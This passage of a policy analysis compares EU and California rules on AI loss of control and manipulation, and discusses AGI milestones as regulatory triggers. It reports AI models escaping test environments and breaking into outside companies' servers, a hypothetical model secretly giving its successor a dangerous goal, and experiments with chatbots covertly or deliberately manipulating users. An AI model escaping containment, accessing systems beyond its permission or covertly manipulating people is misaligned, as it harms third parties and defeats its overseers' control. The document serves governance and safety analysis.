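- **Sabotage of a successor:** a model secretly gives its successor a dangerous goal, and the successor causes a disaster two years later. This could qualify, because the model that contributes to the harm does not have to be the model in the final incident.
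- **Gradual disempowerment:** people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over work and decisions. No model evades control and there is no incident, so SB 53 does not apply.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and developers the statute covers every year, but it does not have to review the single-incident rule. Developers can address part of the problem themselves because they choose their own thresholds. For example, a developer could add up all the harm that one model or one flaw causes over 12 months and treat the total as a single incident.

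The Code covers the first three cases more easily because it has no such rule. It may even cover gradual disempowerment. That scenario would not count as loss of control, because each model may still do what its users ask, but signatories must also look for other risks to society as a whole. The Code's examples of these include concentration of power and threats to democratic processes. Signatories may use criteria other than capability tiers for such risks, which would suit a danger that tests of a single model cannot detect.

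### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded private code. They also broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

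The incident fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks. If the Code's duties applied to the test, OpenAI would have had five days to report the incident after learning that its models were involved. The warning signs in the preceding weeks might also have justified a new risk assessment.

It is less clear whether this was a loss of control. OpenAI failed to direct its models for a time, which is different from losing the ability to direct them or shut them down. The incident is better read as strong evidence of the risk. That is enough to require action, because the Code asks developers to prevent a loss of control. The European Commission uses the term more loosely. It convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models".

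The models' conduct qualifies under SB 53, but the harm was too small. The models carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and evaded their developer's control. Axios describes damage to servers, credentials and code, which involves no deaths or injuries and is very unlikely to have cost $1 billion. A fall in the value of Hugging Face's equity would not count, because SB 53 excludes such losses.

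The incident could still show that a catastrophic risk exists, since a similar escape might do far more damage. But it would be a reportable critical safety incident only under the fourth category, which requires that the models deceived OpenAI and that the escape showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment doesn't necessarily involve deception, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the escape showed such an increase. A developer could therefore conclude in good faith that it did not have to tell California that its models had escaped and hacked another company.

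Other laws may cover what these rules leave out. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

A similar incident at Google shows why the word "evading" matters. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported Google's account of a cybersecurity test in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. If that account is right, the model misunderstood its limits rather than trying to escape them. This would be hard to call evasion, but people had still failed to direct the model reliably.

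### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face incident. By early September it had sent its first known requests for information but had not named the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

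Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. Anthropic's case concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets a company see the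 case file and respond in writing to preliminary findings.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to these activities and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He thinks it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development.

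A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the public has an interest in how companies test models, but it does not show that the exemption ends when a test goes wrong. Under the Commission's reading, whether the law applies would also depend on who the victim was. If the models had broken into a company with no European business, the same containment failure might have remained exempt.

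The Code gives the Commission some support, since signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is a way of complying with the AI Act and cannot extend the Act's reach. The Commission could more safely base its argument on models already on the European market. If an unreleased model escapes and a similar model is on sale, the developer may have to update its risk report on the released model. The Commission could investigate a failure to do so without claiming authority over the test.

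SB 53 does apply to testing, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes development and internal use. A large developer must also explain how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The Hugging Face incident could still fall outside both sets of rules. The European rules set no fixed minimum harm but may not apply to testing, and SB 53 requires more harm or proof of deception.

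### How companies translate the law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines the two sets of definitions and uses "systemic risk" for both the European and the Californian concepts. Its definition of loss of control starts with the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, taken from the Code, then adds evasion of control and the list of serious crimes from SB 53.

The combination is convenient, but it changes some details. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, while OpenAI's summary mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities". An incident with 10 deaths and 200 serious injuries would meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI introduces its figure with "including", so its definition may still cover such a case, as well as harms that don't come from a single incident. But a reader could easily take California's limits as the test for European risks too.

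OpenAI also leaves unsupervised cyberattacks out of its description of loss of control, although SB 53 lists them with the other crimes. OpenAI covers them in its cyber category instead. An escape like the one in July belongs in both categories, so a developer using this approach should assess it under both, so that neither team assumes the other is responsible.

Anthropic's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, to refer to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. The policy's definition requires much more severe harm than California's, under which 51 deaths from a single incident can qualify. But it does not require a single incident, so it can include a slow loss of control that California's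 definition excludes.

Keeping its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes under SB 53 lets Anthropic revise the policy without having to follow a legal definition written for another purpose. But readers have to check which document contains a promise before they know whether California can enforce it. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its published framework, and a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not be covered.

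California can penalize developers for breaking their promises under SB 53, but how well it can enforce a promise depends on the wording. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law in connection with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had complied and described the relevant language in its Preparedness Framework as ambiguous. Because developers write their own thresholds and vague ones are harder to break, the penalty also gives them a reason to promise less.

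## Setting thresholds for persuasion and manipulation

Harmful manipulation is another of the four risks that signatories of the European Code must always assess. Developers have found it even harder to divide into levels than loss of control. OpenAI set four levels for persuasion in 2023 and dropped all of them in 2025. Google has one level, which it calls exploratory.

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do. Manipulation is narrower. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. A threshold could therefore depend on a model's methods or on the changes it causes in people's beliefs and behavior. Google bases its threshold on the changes. Most experiments also measure these changes,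 so their results include honest persuasion as well as manipulation.

### The wordings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models by comparing them with human persuaders:

| Level | What the model can do | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a talk with a randomly chosen person | It is like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
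| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets |

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, while a model could produce it at almost no cost. The company would not release a model still rated High after safeguards, or continue developing one still rated Critical. Around the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

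The two upper levels were almost impossible to test. OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent was, and researchers would have struggled to recruit enough of them for a trial. A direct test of the Critical level would have to get people to harm their own interests, which no ethics board should allow.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not put it on the secondary list for research. The company found that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws and technical standards that show where content came from.

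Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that no such solution could cope with a model at the old Critical level. He also objected to the criterion that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, arguing that persuasion might be reversible in theory, but people under its influence may not want to reverse it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes comments from two other critics and one defender of OpenAI. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as AI seemed to be approaching them. The defender, an AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous, said that persuasion is hard to test before release and much less clear-cut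 than help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Mowshowitz's argument is convincing for the Critical level but weaker for the levels below it, since the effects of ordinary persuasion usually fade. OpenAI could have kept the Critical level as a warning threshold and dropped the lower ones.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a level for harmful manipulation five months later, and the April 2026 version kept its wording. A model reaches the level if it could "systematically and substantially" change the beliefs and behaviour of people who interact with it in certain high-stakes settings that Google identifies, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as covering direct interactions between people and AI, so the level seems to exclude a model that writes fake news articles or social media posts for people who never talk to it.

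The European Code is broader. It covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of a few important decision-makers. California's SB 53 has no similar category.

The Code calls for measurable capability tiers for all four mandatory risks. OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples, but sets no tiers for it because OpenAI prefers to monitor use after release. This appears to fall short of the Code, but the document is a public summary of a longer framework, which may contain tiers.

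### AI against expert persuaders

By 2025, researchers had shown that chatbots could change political opinions. Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments in which chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, mainly by presenting relevant facts. In another set of large experiments, factual detail affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did. It was still unclear whether AI could be more persuasive than highly skilled, strongly motivated people.

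*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

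| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were well prepared and had an incentive to win. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

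The AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

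These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a long conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began.

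For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers expressed the results as changes in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one and just large enough to be statistically significant.

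Lack of opportunity explains part of this gap. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though participants were paid to use the service regularly and changes were made to encourage more talk about the economy. But even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of an open conversation. The covert mentions were short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in open conversations, and people who saw more of them were no more persuaded.

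Timing may explain some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the covert argument's effect was larger, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

The covert campaign also made users slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

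### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies Google's level to a real model, using a study with 610 participants in Britain. Most talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use. The rest read cards with arguments for one side. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor did. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level or come near the alert threshold.

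The report's section on manipulation gives no figure for that alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much more persuasive a model would have to be before Google acted. Relying on comparisons with the previous model is also risky. If about 420 people talked to each model and half of them changed their minds, a difference of less than about 7 percentage points would not be statistically significant. Several models in a row could each be 5 points more persuasive than the last without any of these comparisons showing a significant difference. The comparison with the cards could reveal the trend if Google kept using the same cards.

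Akbulut and colleagues extended this work with nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate people. Another had the same goal but no such instructions, and a third group of participants read cards instead.

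In the policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A threshold based on counting manipulative techniques could therefore flag a model that doesn't change people's minds and miss a more persuasive one that uses fewer of these techniques.

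The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google's level refers to "identified" high-stakes contexts, so whether a model reaches it could depend on which contexts the company identifies and where it runs the tests.

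### Why effect size is not harm

If 5% of a population talks to an AI that moves their support for a policy by 21 percentage points, and nobody else changes their mind, average support moves by about 1 point (5% × 21). Eight weeks of covert argument produced a shift of roughly the same size.

The result changes a great deal with reach, persistence and counter-persuasion, even though the model stays the same:

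| Scenario | Calculation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% × 21 | 1.05 |
| The AI reaches 0.5% of people | 0.5% × 21 | 0.1 |
| The AI reaches 50% of people | 50% × 21 | 10.5 |
| Only 15% of the effect lasts until the vote | 5% × 21 × 0.15 | 0.16 |
| An equally persuasive AI reaches 4% for the other side | (5% − 4%) × 21 | 0.2 |
| The AI reaches 50%, its opponent reaches 40%, and 15% of the effect lasts | (50% − 40%) × 21 × 0.15 | 0.3 |

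The 15% figure comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, where 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained. They measured agreement on a scale, not the share of people in favour, so the figure is only a rough guide. The table also assumes that people don't pass on what they have heard, and that those who talk to an AI about politics are as easy to persuade as anyone else, though they are probably more interested in politics and so harder to persuade.

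The hardest part of a campaign is reaching enough people. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. A campaign could instead approach people itself. Holding 14-minute conversations with 5% of an electorate of 50 million, or 2.5 million people, would take human canvassers about 580,000 hours. This would cost more than £80 million at the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers. AI could do the same work for far less, but the campaign would still have to persuade 2.5 million people to take part.

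The harm also depends on which decision the shift in opinion affects. A shift of 1 point could reverse a referendum that would have ended 49.5% to 50.5%, but would not change the outcome of one that would have ended 40% to 60%. One conversation that persuades a central banker or a general could matter more than a million that persuade voters.

### What to measure

Each unit that a threshold could use leaves out something important:

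| Unit | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Effect compared with a human | AI leads elite debaters by 4.6 points | How many people the AI reaches, and whether the human was dangerous in the first place |
| Effect per contact | One open conversation moves support by 21 points | How often such conversations happen, and how long the effect lasts |
| Real-world behaviour | AI raises donations by 21 pence out of £1 | Decisions with higher stakes, such as voting or refusing a vaccine |
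| Scale of use | A campaign holds a million conversations | Whether the conversations change anyone's mind, and any use the developer can't see |
| Willingness to persuade | A model agrees to argue for an extreme cause | Whether its arguments work |

A threshold based on comparison with humans is the easiest to understand, but it is no longer useful as a warning. In text, AI already beats the best human persuaders researchers have tested. This does not show that any country is in danger, because champion debaters never threatened one. The comparison also depends on the rules of the contest, since the AI tied with humans when it was limited to human speed.

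Behaviour is better evidence than stated opinion, because people may say they agree with something and do nothing about it. But experiments can ethically involve only small stakes, so they are least informative about the decisions that matter most.

Measuring whether a model is willing to persuade people is useful for checking its safeguards. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. Such refusals can prevent some misuse, but they would not stop a campaign that argued for an ordinary policy in millions of conversations.

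### Model thresholds or monitoring

The evidence favours monitoring how people use a model over relying on a threshold for the model itself. In the table of scenarios, the average shift varies a hundredfold when only reach changes. No test before release can measure reach, but a developer can see part of it afterwards.

Tests before release are still useful for deciding how closely to monitor. Suppose a developer wants to investigate any campaign that could move an electorate of 50 million by 0.1 points. If one conversation moves support by 21 points in tests, a campaign would have to reach about 240,000 people, so the developer should set its trigger at that number. If a new model moved support by 42 points, the developer should lower the trigger to 120,000 before release. These triggers are cautious because the calculation assumes that the effect does not fade and that nobody argues back.

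A developer cannot monitor a model after someone steals it or after the developer publishes its weights. The people running a campaign can also spread the work across several companies' models, so that no single company sees the whole operation. Developers should therefore share information about campaigns they detect, and set a stricter limit on persuasiveness for models whose weights they plan to publish.

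A company's own monitoring also cannot protect the public if the company is doing the persuading. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. They could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political.

A threshold for the model makes most sense at the extreme that OpenAI described in 2023, where a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A few conversations with the right people might then be enough to cause severe harm, and monitoring could detect them too late. Current models seem well short of this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, but they gave up nothing by changing their minds, and most of the AI's effect faded within months. Developers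 could set an alert threshold for models whose effects on people's views don't fade, or that get most people to make a real sacrifice in an experiment. Either result would justify close study before release, even if nobody had yet used the model in a campaign.

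## Using general milestones such as AGI as triggers

The thresholds described so far are based on specific dangers, such as a novice making a weapon or a chatbot campaign changing an election result. A developer or government could instead tie obligations to an AI's general level of ability, however it might be used. The best-known level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Superintelligence means AI that is well beyond that level.

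General milestones are most appealing when nobody can describe the path to harm. Gradual disempowerment, for example, requires no particular dangerous skill, so tests for such skills could miss it. A general milestone might also catch dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### AGI in OpenAI's charter and contracts

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans, or how to measure "most". This vagueness became a practical problem in 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the companies' attempts to deal with it.

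OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit. According to documents that The Information obtained, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than the wording in OpenAI's charter, but profits depend on the market as well as the technology. A company with mediocre models and no competitors might meet the threshold before a company with far better models whose prices are kept low by competition.

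In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and the share of revenue OpenAI paid it. The contract also relied partly on computing power, which both companies could measure. OpenAI announced that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, the models would be subject to computing power thresholds set well above the largest systems of the time.

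Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the clause in April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In every version of the clause, the declaration affected who owned and paid for the technology but did not require any safeguards.

### The drop-in remote worker

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a company could take on much as it would a person working from home, by giving it an account, a manager and a job. This milestone is a broader version of the job-based thresholds for AI research. Employers would be the natural judges of whether a system has reached it, since they would decide whether to use the system in place of a person. People use the term mainly to discuss forecasts, so reaching the milestone triggers no set obligation.

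Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The baseline is human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people start working with AI.

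*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, uses a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. The leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This avoids the problem of requiring full automation, because AI could be worth more than the engineers even if the company still needed some of them. But a company never faces that choice, so someone would have to ask its managers what they would do.

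The most direct test of remote work is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with Scale Labs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. That averages at least 25 hours per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

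When the index came out, the best system automated 2.5% of projects (6 of 240). Less than a year later, in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 projects). Fable 5 was still a long way from replacing freelancers in general, though more capable models have appeared since.

A trigger based on this index would depend heavily on who did the judging. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. With a threshold of 15%, GPT-5.5 would have crossed it according to the AI judge, but no model would have crossed it until Fable 5 according to the human judges.

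Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. The test had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model could reach that average by getting about two-thirds of the way through every task, which might not replace anyone, or by doing seven tasks perfectly and almost nothing on the other four, which would automate seven kinds of work. A trigger should therefore be based on the number of finished tasks as well as the average score.

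In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Passing such tests would still not prove that a model could do a whole job. Benchmark tasks tend to be well defined and self-contained, as *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out.

### Attempts to score AGI

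In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there." Neither named a test for AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with many of the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, and concluded that no generally accepted test exists.

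The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made one of the more specific proposals. They listed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general ability. This sets a clear pass mark, but a model could fail two tasks completely and still pass, and nobody has attached any obligation to passing.

Scores can also depend on the software around a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The same model would cross a 90% threshold with the second setup but not the first. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

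It is also unclear whether a single system must have all the required abilities. Within days of Brockman's statement, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a stronger internal model produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. That result would count under a rule about everything a company can do with its models, but it would not count towards Astra's score under a rule about a single model.

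### A two-month time horizon

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher would need, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. An independent body would decide whether a model had crossed this threshold. According to the paper, self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators.

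This is the most exact of the general milestones, because it specifies what to measure, what level counts, who decides and what happens next. But it doesn't specify whether "two months" means full-time work, which is about 350 hours, or calendar time, which is about 1,460. The proposal assumes that horizons double every 3.5 months, so the calendar reading would put the halt about seven months later.

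By the proposal's estimate, the world had roughly two years to prepare. The horizon would grow about 116-fold in that time, so it would have to start at about three hours to reach 350. But the Forecasting Research Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos preview already had an 80% time horizon of just over three hours that month, and its 50% horizon must have been longer. If the proposal's threshold is in working hours, the halt was probably less than two years away.

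Time horizons are also less general than they appear. On the Remote Labor Index, models did not do worse on projects that took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons do not suit remote work as a whole. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities are becoming harder to measure even for AI research.

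The proposal calls two months "somewhat arbitrary" but argues that making a concrete commitment in advance is not. That is a good reason to choose some number, but it does not show that a model with a ten-week horizon is much more dangerous than one with a six-week horizon. Part of the proposal's appeal is political. In the discussion below it, one participant agreed that stopping immediately would be ideal but thought people would more readily accept a future threshold.

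### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a measure that does not refer to jobs or tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki reasons that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence.

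The usual figure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
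| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The last column assumes natural logarithms. It is hard to choose a limit because the differences look tiny, and a rise from 40% to 47% does not suggest that a model will start making mathematical discoveries.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not say where the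 first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A commentary with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a fair description until someone sets a numerical limit and names who will judge compliance.

However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and that scores are hard to compare between developers, who split text into pieces differently and use different data. OpenAI's figures show little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though models learned to reason at length in that time. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Mowshowitz still considers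 it useful for tracking models within one family, and Cotra calls it a natural metric to set limits around.

### How the definition changes the date

The choice of definition can move a milestone by decades:

| Milestone | Test | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, according to Brockman | None stated | Already here in September 2026 |
| Two-month time horizon | Half of the tasks that take a skilled person two months | About 2028, on the proposal's estimate |
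| AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The institute asked them and the experts when most members of its panel would agree that AGI existed. The dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, so an even chance by 2050 on that assumption is only about a 40% chance overall. The experts also disagree with one another and are individually unsure. Their median forecasts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

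The same panel may have underestimated AI before. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI disclosed its proposed solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, within a year of that report. In most of its forecasts, the panel also expected far less progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

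This is a reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050, but the strict definition explains much of the gap. The models tested on the Remote Labor Index could not do some tasks that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. Because the institute's definition covers every occupation, a single job that AI could not do could delay AGI for years after AI had transformed the others.

### Superintelligence in a bill and an executive order

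In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on artificial superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules, and development of the most advanced systems would pause until it had done so. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

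Both halves of the definition are hard to apply. The first doesn't specify whether a system has to exceed an average person or the best experts, and nobody can safely test the second. The bill partly makes up for this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions.

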